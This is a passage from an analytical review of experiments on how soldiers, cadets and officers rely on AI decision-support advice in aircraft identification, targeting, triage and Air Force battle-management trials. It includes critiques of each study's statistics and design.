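Evidence from other countries is thin. Lushenko (2026) suggests that senior British officers judge AI by much the same factors as Americans, but the research he cites is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push people beyond normal human capabilities. For that research, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (2025), Miron, Sattler and colleagues surveyed 43 serving personnel and held nine focus groups on principles such as informed consent, dignity and privacy. A soldier's views on taking a performance-enhancing drug are weak evidence of whether that soldier would accept a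 target recommendation. Researchers have also surveyed Australian and Korean soldiers about AI, but Lushenko describes those studies as more descriptive than experimental and says they do not address trust in working with machines.

### Identifying an aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, observed what people did when an adviser disagreed with them. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. The experiment went as follows:

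1. Participants did five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, and learned after each whether they had been right.
2. They then did ten test rounds with only 10 or 7 seconds to look and with features partly or wholly hidden. The last five rounds were harder.
3. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through it.
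4. They could then keep their answer or change it. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

The adviser was only a line of text, and the researchers randomized whether its advice was correct. An algorithm described as "extensively tested" was therefore wrong about half the time, as was one described as still in testing. The researchers describe giving feedback only in the practice rounds, so participants probably could not have discovered this.

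Random advice lets researchers see how often wrong advice misleads people, with far fewer trials than an accurate tool would require. But it also makes it harder to say who was at fault when a participant follows wrong advice. A participant who is unsure about an aircraft and has read that the adviser was extensively tested has a good reason to defer to it, even though its recommendation may be worthless.

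Participants generally gave more weight to advisers that had been tested extensively. Among these advisers, the human analyst most often led them to change their answers, but when advisers were still being tested, the algorithm did so more often. Less skilled participants also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

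### When a little knowledge of AI goes with more reliance

Horowitz and Kahn expected the relationship between knowledge of AI and reliance on it to follow a curve. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it. Those who know a little would overrate both the technology and their own understanding of it, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, while those who know a lot would recognise its limits. To test this, they gave each participant an AI background score from 0 to 1, which combined two quiz questions, exposure to AI in the news or through friends or work, and experience such as programming or using AI applications.

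Roughly as expected, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the lowest scores to 25% at the peak, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. People who had merely heard and read more about AI were thus more easily swayed than those who had not.

These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance in general rather than automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring good judgement in a separate comparison of people who had done badly during practice. Among these people's switches from wrong to right or right to wrong, the share that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

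The evidence is also weakest at the highest levels of background, so the initial rise in the curve is better supported than the later fall. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both quiz questions completely right, so the estimates for very knowledgeable people depend on few cases. The 16% estimate seems to go beyond the data. The researchers' statistical model includes background as 1.289x − 1.547x², where x is the score. It gives 16% when x is 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where it gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background.

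The rise is a plausible warning about short AI courses, which may take people from no knowledge to a little. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not teach participants about AI, and people who read about AI may differ in other ways from people who don't. The same person might also react differently to a lesson about how AI fails than to a news story about what it can do.

### West Point cadets and young members of the public

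In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They recruited from a compulsory international relations course, which let them reach students from every subject. Of the 529 cadets they emailed, 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

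There were reasons to expect either group to do worse. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand decisions to software, especially if they have little technical knowledge. But cadets learn about military technology and the use of AI, and they know they may one day depend on such tools in combat. The table gives background on the two groups and the main results for the five easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the advice against the image.

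| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Trials in which they rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

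Cadets and comparable members of the public showed a statistically significant difference in following wrong advice, but not in rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

The figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public understate how often people followed wrong advice. They seem to be shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was correct. Of the 2,360 cadet trials, half were easy and 44% came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easy trials with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 reported. Kahn and colleagues provide better estimates from a regression on 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. Allowing for differences in age, sex, practice score,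 AI background and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. The public's rate is still about twice the cadets', but the comparison depends on only 20 cases of cadets following wrong advice.

The experiment covered only one form of automation bias, accepting the software's errors. The software identified every aircraft as friendly or enemy, so participants could not miss something because it failed to alert them.

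Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they read that it had not (4.6%). Young members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate either way (11.7% and 11.4%). A user with calibrated trust should take test evidence into account, as the cadets did, but in this experiment the statement about testing did not indicate how accurate the adviser was. A cadet who gives weight to testing still depends on someone to report the tests honestly and to say what conditions they covered.

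A larger share of cadets than of the public said that AI has many beneficial applications and is exciting, but a larger share also said it is dangerous. Among the public, agreement that AI is more accurate than people exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by 7. These differences were not visible in the overall trust scores, which were 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public. Although the two scores were almost the same, one group followed wrong advice twice as often as the other, and in the regression an individual's trust score was not linked to following wrong advice. This is a further reason not to treat surveys of stated trust as forecasts of what users will do.

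### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, helps to explain the cadets' better performance, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), nevertheless presents training as the established cause. The article also describes the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the experiment did not use one. Horowitz told the outlet that training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the armed forces as a whole.

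The experiment compared cadets with members of the public, not trained with untrained cadets or the same cadets before and after a course, and the two groups differed in many ways besides training. West Point selects its students. All the cadets attended an American military academy, while the public group came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public group, and 59% of them had studied science or engineering, compared with 36%. The cadets may also have tried harder, because identifying an aircraft is closer to their future work than to that of most 22-year-olds.

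In the regression, a person's AI background had no detectable effect on how often they followed wrong advice, while belonging to the West Point group still had one. This gives no sign that teaching about AI explains the difference between cadets and civilians, but it does not rule out an effect of knowledge. With only 870 trials, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and their linear model might have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey.

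Kahn and colleagues use that curve to argue that cadets start past the point where people rely on AI most. The simple averages from 2022 support this, since reliance peaked at a background score of about 0.2 and the cadets averaged 0.41. But the fitted curve, which adjusts for age, education and other factors, peaks at about 0.42 (1.289 / (2 × 1.547)), which puts the average cadet at the peak, where people should be most easily swayed. The two studies weighted the parts of the score slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the fitted curve gives little support to the idea that AI knowledge protected the cadets.

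The three years between the surveys also make the groups harder to compare. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by May 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for comparing the groups anyway: the task does not depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first reason is partly sound, but the researchers were measuring reactions to AI advice as well as the ability to recognise a tail. The second is hard to reconcile with their own remark that some of the cadets' higher AI scores come from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. In the third, they assume what the comparison was supposed to show. Repeating the survey with young civilians now would be a better way to check whether the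 gap affected the results.

Skill at the task may explain more than either AI knowledge or the date. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. Suppose participants took "extensive testing" to mean that the adviser was right 90% of the time. By the formula for disagreements given earlier, someone who is right 52% of the time should then expect the adviser to be right in 89% of disagreements, while a cadet who is right 77% of the time should expect 73%. Both have reason to switch, but the first person's reason is much stronger. Some of what the researchers count as automation bias in the public may be a sensible response by people who knew they could not do the task.

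The groups still differed after the regression adjusted for practice scores. But five rounds are a rough measure of skill. A person who is right 77% of the time in the long run will get all five right about 27% of the time, and three or fewer right about a third of the time. Adjusting for this score therefore removes only part of the effect of real skill, and the estimated effect of West Point may include the rest.

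If skill is the explanation, armed forces would do better to make sure that image analysts can identify a launcher without help than to teach them how neural networks work. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, which also fits this explanation. Whatever protected them seems to apply to advice in general, and it may come from confidence in their own reading of the images.

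Stubbornness could also explain much of this result. Cadets changed their answers only about half as often as the public did, and someone who never changes an answer will never follow wrong advice. Telling good judgement from stubbornness requires knowing how often each group accepted correct advice after making a mistake.

### What the figure for rejected advice measures

The published figures for algorithm aversion probably don't answer that question. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and say that they looked only at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The counts do not fit that description. In a choice between two answers, advice that is right or wrong at random will contradict the first answer only about half the time, however skilled the participant is. For cadets, that would be about 260 of the easy trials with AI advice,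 but the table lists 516, nearly all of them.

A second calculation supports the same conclusion. If half of the 516 recommendations were correct, cadets received correct advice about 258 times. The researchers count 229 of these as rejections. But cadets can reject correct advice only when their own first answer was wrong. They were wrong 23% of the time in the practice rounds, which would give about 59 such cases. The test rounds were harder, but even cadets who guessed every time would have been wrong in only about 129 cases. So most of the 229 "rejections" were probably cases in which a cadet gave the right answer, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer.

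This would also explain why the two groups have almost the same score. If the measure counts everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer, a person who never changes an answer will score about 50%. Both groups rarely changed their answers, so both scored a little below that, at 44.4% and 45.1%. The similar scores therefore don't show whether cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians. The figures also don't support the researchers' finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, because only the aversion count includes people who agreed with the AI.

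Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, which is that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in that answer. Because the researchers recorded each first answer, they could easily fix this by counting only the trials in which the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, and reporting how often each group changed its answer. Until someone does so, it remains possible that West Point cadets avoid wrong advice partly by ignoring advice in general.

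This criticism does not undermine the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Participants could be misled into an error only if they had been right at first. Cadets were better at the task and so were right more often, which gave them more chances to be misled. It is less certain how far the finding extends beyond cadets. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers, other services, and officers in the middle or late stages of their careers. Israeli experiments on targeting have used tools closer to those that staffs use.

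### Advice on a choice with no correct answer

Cadets can be much easier to sway when they have no image to check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets (average age 19) who spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both gave the same kind of help with gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

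At the end, each cadet faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with about four million. After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets then changed their answers: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The typical answer moved one step towards the recommendation.

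The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if that meant losing more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers the first time, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Many of these cadets seem to have followed whichever consideration they had heard last.

Every cadet received advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers if simply asked again. The dilemma was also far removed from any decision a young officer will face, and because it has no correct answer, changing one's mind can't count as automation bias. But commanders often have to weigh a risk to their own troops against a risk to civilians, and they can't settle such choices by checking a second sensor. Nearly half of the cadets changed their answers after a single written recommendation, and it made almost no difference whether the recommendation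 came from a robot or a person.

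## Experiments with realistic tools, and what explanations change

Identifying an aircraft by its tail has little in common with approving a strike from a screen of compiled intelligence. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) is probably the closest public experiment to that job. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July. It is by Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, and Michael Gross, a political scientist, both at the University of Haifa, and Ryan Shandler, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

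### A replica of a targeting tool

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve proposed strikes. Some received intelligence from an AI tool and others from human intelligence officers, so the researchers could compare how readily people approved strikes based on each source. The scenarios also differed in collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property. The description suggested that officers might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

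Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the AI tool, especially when collateral damage was high, according to Shereshevsky's summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

The second experiment added an explanation feature. According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the strike scenarios now came with three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two groups. The more cautious claim in the paper's abstract is that explanation features reduced aversion to the algorithm and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. That claim seems safer, because a gap can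 exist but be too small to detect. If the source data appeared only in the second experiment, the comparison is also weaker than it would be if a single experiment had randomly assigned some participants to receive the data.

The same reader reports that approval of strikes was higher among participants who were male, were politically conservative, or had a stronger desire for revenge on the adversary. Technological literacy was related to how sure participants felt about their decisions. An armed force can't infer from this whether technically literate officers would choose better, because feeling sure of a decision doesn't make it right.

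### What the preference for a human source means

A sensible officer could produce the same pattern that the researchers call algorithm aversion. Suppose an officer thinks a target is genuine with probability 0.93 when a trusted intelligence officer proposes it, and 0.88 when the software does. If a wrongful strike does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, a strike is worthwhile when the probability that the target is genuine exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83, so the officer approves both. If the ratio rises to ten because more civilians live nearby, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and the officer approves only the human analyst's target. The same small difference in expected reliability therefore changes the officer's decision only when the stakes are higher.

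Whether this is aversion or calibrated trust depends on how reliable the two sources really are, which a difference in approval rates cannot show.

For the same reason, a preference for human sources does not rule out automation bias. If only half of all recommendations are sound, and officers approve 80% of those from people and 70% of those from software, they prefer people but still approve far too many of the software's targets. The Israeli experiments do contradict a narrower and very common belief, that officers defer to a recommendation because a machine produced it. Shereshevsky complains, with good reason, that legal and ethical scholars repeat this belief so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence.

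The result also counts against one explanation of why people might over-rely on software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people escape guilt by letting a machine share the responsibility. If this were the main influence, officers should have relied on the tool most when many civilians might die, but they relied on it least then. A human analyst may be a better buffer because, unlike software, an intelligence officer can be questioned afterwards and can take some of the blame.

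An officer who badly wants to strike, for revenge or for political reasons, may accept a weak recommendation because it supports a strike, whether it came from a person or from software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found something similar in public administration. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. People overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but some followed its advice selectively, when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Such people would pass a test for automation bias because they do reject the software's advice, but they would still let through the errors that suit them. Showing them more source data might not help much if they also read ambiguous data selectively.

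### Reactions in a study and in a war

Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader cited the paper's mention of reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Officers who distrusted a tool would probably not approve its targets that fast.

The objection is strongest against the overall level of approval, since people who know that researchers will read their answers may want to look careful, and no commander is waiting for the next target. But both groups in the experiment were under the same scrutiny, so general caution alone would not explain the gap between them. Scrutiny would have to make people more suspicious of software than of intelligence officers. That could happen, because participants who see an AI tool on the screen can easily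 guess that the study is about trust in AI.

Tempo is a more serious difficulty, because an officer with 20 seconds cannot compare three pieces of source data with the recommendation. The explanation feature may therefore help least where approvals are fastest. Someone who has approved 200 targets without hearing of a mistake may also stop opening the source data, which a survey experiment is too short to show. The absence of real consequences could make participants more willing to approve a strike, since no one is harmed, or more willing to refuse one, since refusing cannot leave a real rocket crew free to fire.

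The link between revenge and approval suggests that participants did bring some of their wartime feelings to the task. Shereshevsky accepts that this is a single study with clear limitations. It seems to be good evidence of how Israeli personnel respond to a tool when they have time to think, but weak evidence of how staff in a headquarters would respond in the first weeks of a war.

Reluctance to approve each target also doesn't mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the greater danger of these tools may be the number of lawful targets they supply. Shereshevsky compares a human staff that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the first and only 40% of the second, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the human staff and 7,300 from the software. The approval rates are invented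 and the argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, but it shows why an experiment that measures decisions one at a time can't settle how a tool affects a war.

### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. They recorded what the trainees did in a simulation that showed a weapon sight on the screen and gave them only seconds to decide.

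Each participant played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The briefing said that the area was hostile and that civilians there carried weapons. Participants could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They then watched 12 video clips of role players, each about 20 seconds long, and either clicked the mouse to shoot the person who appeared or let the clip run out.

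In one series of clips, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and approached a friendly soldier. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels imitating Athena AI, an object-recognition product, and some of these labels were wrong. Shooting was right when the person posed a genuine threat, for example by aiming a rifle at friendly troops, and wrong when the person held a camera or a phone.

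Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference in either series, whether the footage was sharp or blurred. Dobos and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists about military AI share an untested assumption that users will take notice of what the tool displays.

They offer several reasons why these users might not have. The briefing warned that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some participants to ignore them altogether. People also tend to prefer what they can see for themselves to second-hand information, and familiar methods to new ones. The rules of engagement may be another reason, because participants had to judge what a person intended, in a place where civilians also carried weapons. Even a correct "rifle" label would only have identified what the person was carrying, leaving participants to make the harder judgement about intent themselves.

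Dobos and colleagues describe participants as confident in what they saw, and suggest that future tests use situations where the right decision is less obvious. Their published coefficients suggest that the right decision was not obvious in some of the situations they tested. If their statistical model is an ordinary logit, the usual kind for choices between two options, the coefficients imply the following chances of a correct decision, averaged over clothing or sex and over the different labels.

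| Clips | Footage | Armed person | Unarmed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from a cabin | Sharper | 93% | 29% |
| Approaching from a cabin | Blurred | 82% | 14% |
| Walking past | Sharper | 96% | 94% |
| Walking past | Blurred | 98% | 87% |

In the first row, the model's intercept is 0.84 and the coefficient for the object carried is −1.72, with a rifle coded as −1 and a camera as +1. The camera clips score 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, which converts to a 0.29 probability of not firing. Participants therefore fired more often than not when a stranger with a camera approached a friendly soldier.

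This makes the result more troubling than the conclusion that labels are harmless suggests. In the cabin clips with a camera, participants badly needed help and had a correct label. Ignoring a tool does little harm when people are already right, but here they seem to have ignored it when they were wrong. This looks like under-reliance, though participants may have recognized the camera and fired because the approach itself looked threatening.

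The experiment also gives stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one, and a moderate effect remains possible with this sample. In the sharper cabin clips, participants were right about 70% of the time in an average scenario. The estimated effect of correct labels, relative to that average, was zero, but the margin of error runs from 61% to 78% accuracy. In the blurred cabin clips, estimated accuracy was higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, which is most likely noise.

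The Australians resemble the West Point cadets, who seldom followed wrong advice about an aircraft they could see. Both groups were young officers in training who had an image to judge and mostly trusted themselves. The Israeli participants were judging intelligence compiled by someone or something else. The Australian findings may apply to an operator watching live video but not to a commander who sees a target file.

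### Users who know neither the tool nor the task

For the pilot study in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 263 civilians without medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Participants decided which of two casualties to treat first. The study was part of In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that examines whether people will delegate hard decisions to software that decides as they would.

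Participants first made their own choices in four written scenarios. They then saw the choice of an artificial decision-maker in similar scenarios, with details such as the injury changed to make the resemblance less obvious. It chose either the same way as the participant or the opposite way. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, a second saw the explanation automatically, and a third got no explanation. Everyone rated how much they trusted the decision-maker on a five-point scale.

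Agreement between the software and the participant had the clearest effect on trust. When the software had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. In the group with no explanation, the odds were 0.64 times those in the group with the button, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference compared with the button (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.82).

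Smith and colleagues' regression does not support their further conclusion that explanations worked best for people who already agreed with the software, reinforcing trust more than creating it. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among people who disagreed with the software and by about 0.90 among people who agreed, so the lack of an explanation seems to have mattered less to those who agreed. The difference between the two groups is far from significant (p = 0.36), and the safest reading is that the pilot does not show who benefits from explanations.

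The effect of agreement is more worrying for users who don't know the task. A skilled analyst's agreement is useful evidence. In the earlier truck example, the noon detector was right 90% of the time on its own and 97% of the time when a fairly good analyst agreed with it. But someone who can only guess between two answers will agree with a right answer as often as with a wrong one, so when they agree with the same detector, the chance that it is right stays at 90%. The triage pilot suggests that agreeing would still make them trust the tool more.

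The triage scenarios had no agreed right answer, since DARPA's programme is about decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Smith and colleagues could therefore measure only trust, not whether explanations led to better treatment of the casualties. The pilot's participants also had less at stake and less training than almost any military user. The pilot is most relevant to a staff officer who has to approve the output of a tool in someone else's specialty, such as an infantry officer reading a satellite analysis or a cyber assessment.

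### More acceptance or better judgement

An explanation feature can lead people to accept more recommendations without helping them tell good ones from bad. For example, a wary user who sees 80 sound recommendations and 20 faulty ones might accept 60% of each kind, or 48 sound and 12 faulty. A feature that only makes the tool more persuasive might raise acceptance to 80% of each kind, or 64 sound and 16 faulty. With a feature that exposes errors, the user might also accept 80 recommendations, but 76 would be sound and 4 faulty.

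Both features raise acceptance from 60 to 80, so they would look equally successful in a survey that recorded only approvals. The first increases the number of correct decisions, because the tool is usually right, but it also leads users to approve four more faulty targets. Those four might matter more than the 16 extra sound ones.

The Israeli result, a smaller gap between software and human analysts, could come from either kind of feature. Participants evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully, which favours the second kind, but thinking harder about a recommendation does not necessarily lead to the right answer. A direct test would plant errors that officers could find by checking the source data, such as an outdated address or a photograph of the wrong building, and count how many officers found them. It would also include errors that officers could not find this way, to see whether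 the extra detail made them too confident.

Source data may also close the gap even if nobody becomes better at spotting errors. An officer who sees only a conclusion has to judge whoever or whatever produced it. Once the evidence is on the screen, it matters less whether a person or a program compiled it. This is probably the best argument for showing source data to users without technical expertise, because they can often judge the intelligence itself even though they can't judge the software.

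Source data also has weaknesses, since the reports on display may share a single origin. Suppose a target has a 0.5 probability of being genuine, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the target is genuine as if it is not. Three independent reports raise the probability to 0.96, which would pass the illustrative strike threshold of 0.91. If all three repeat one informant's claim, the probability is only 0.75. An explanation feature that showed where each report came from would let the user tell the two cases apart.

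The user also cannot see what the display leaves out. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post who describes having worked with intelligence analysts, argues that when people handled every step, they could check information two or three times and rate its reliability, and enough of what they left out still reached analysts to make them cautious. Software can omit a report without leaving any trace. Robinson is only recalling his own experience, and human staffs lose reports too, but his point about selection is sound. If a tool has ten reports and displays the three that best support its recommendation, a careful reader of those three will become more convinced whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Displaying the strongest evidence against the recommendation would better help users question it.

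### Confidence levels, alternatives and deciding first

A general warning that the tool can be wrong, like the one the Australian trainees received, can lower trust overall, but it applies equally to every recommendation. A calibrated confidence level for each recommendation can help users decide which ones to doubt. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues did about as well with three confidence levels as with exact probabilities. If that holds for military users, a tool could show "low", "medium" or "high" confidence with little loss in performance, which would suit people who aren't used to reading probabilities.

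Smith and colleagues are less optimistic about inexperienced users. They cite research by Zhang and colleagues to argue that people who lack expertise in a subject may be unable to make sense of an AI's confidence or reasons. They also cite a study by Mahmood and colleagues, whose participants understood a model more accurately after taking part in mock training of it. Those participants also trusted AI more, so here too researchers would need to check whether the added trust was deserved.

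There is less evidence on displaying alternatives. A detector that displays "launcher 0.55, farm truck 0.40" instead of just "launcher" gives an analyst a rival explanation to test, for example by looking for irrigation pipes. The cadets in the wartime dilemma experiment, who often followed the last argument they heard, might have been less easily swayed if they had seen both sides at once, but the experiment didn't test this. A planning tool could also defeat the purpose of showing alternatives by offering one serious plan and two poor ones.

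Making users decide before they see the advice protects their independent judgement and gives a unit a record of how often people and software disagree. The protection is incomplete, because the cadets chose first and nearly half still switched after receiving advice. Deciding first can also make people stubborn, as in the civilian datasets of Berger and colleagues, where participants mostly kept their first answers. Participants also largely kept to their own view in the West Point experiment, where they answered first, and in the Australian one, where they saw the image and the label together. Because each of these experiments fixed the order of advice and they differed in much else, they cannot show how much the order itself matters.

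Deciding first also takes time, and it works only if the user has evidence to judge. An analyst can name the vehicle before the software's label appears, but a commander who receives a finished target file can form a view first only if the staff present the evidence before the recommendation. The step therefore makes most sense for the analyst who identifies the target, particularly when civilians are nearby and the staff have another minute.

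## Military exercises and trials

Unlike most survey experiments with officers, exercises put participants in a crew, with tasks building up and software that has to run. The most detailed public results come from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building decision-support tools alongside the people who will try them. Most of these people are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a radar plane or a control centre on the ground.

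The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the first three DASH rounds focused on one of these decisions, and a later trial, MASH, combined the tools from those rounds. The table gives the main results the Air Force has published.

| Trial | Problem | Speed with the tools | Number of options | Validity |
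|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about a given object | Seven times as fast | Three times as many valid ones | Software errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Software about as accurate as people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action | Up to 90% faster | No figure | Best tool 97%, people 48% |
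| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure | No figure |

### The first two rounds

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a first round in which American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with new software. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers had built tools that recommended, for example, whether to attack, rescue or resupply a given object. Henley writes for Air Force public affairs, and the figures come from the officers running the trials.

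The battle managers used the tools second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier scenarios. Giving half the crews the tools first would have controlled for practice. The seven-fold gain in speed is for people and software working together, but the figures for options and errors are for the software's answers alone. Those figures don't measure the quality of the decisions after battle managers had accepted, changed or rejected the answers.

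For the second round, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that developers watched crews work without help, then built and adjusted their tools, and that final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools. The software ranked the available weapons and often gave reasons. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part, told DefenseScoop that a task took about 10 minutes in the baseline run.

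Officers have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team leading the trials, said the machines were 16 times as fast as people. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast overall, or 400 times as fast per option. The officers were probably timing different things. None of these figures measures how long a battle manager needed to check a recommendation.

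Some of the recommendations were wrong. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A user needs to know both the weapon and the weather to catch this. The scenarios included other services' equipment, which many participants did not know well enough to catch such errors. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of that equipment, but he valued a tool that suggested options a battle manager would not have considered. Users are therefore least able to check such a tool's suggestions about unfamiliar equipment, where it helps them most.

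The tools can also produce more options than a crew can review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A crew with an hour to review one tool's solutions would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Users therefore rely on the ranking, but the Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked option was valid.

During the trial, about 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The organisers could have counted how many of the faulty recommendations the battle managers caught, but they have published no such count.

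### The coalition round

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third round, in which British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools to generate complete courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and the Air Force considered 48% of their options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool.

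The Air Force ran the trial and also judged the answers. In its release, it does not say how many plans the percentages cover, what made a plan valid, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. It compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, without giving the other tools' scores. It also does not separate the results by country, so the coalition round provides little evidence about whether British or Canadian users respond differently from Americans.

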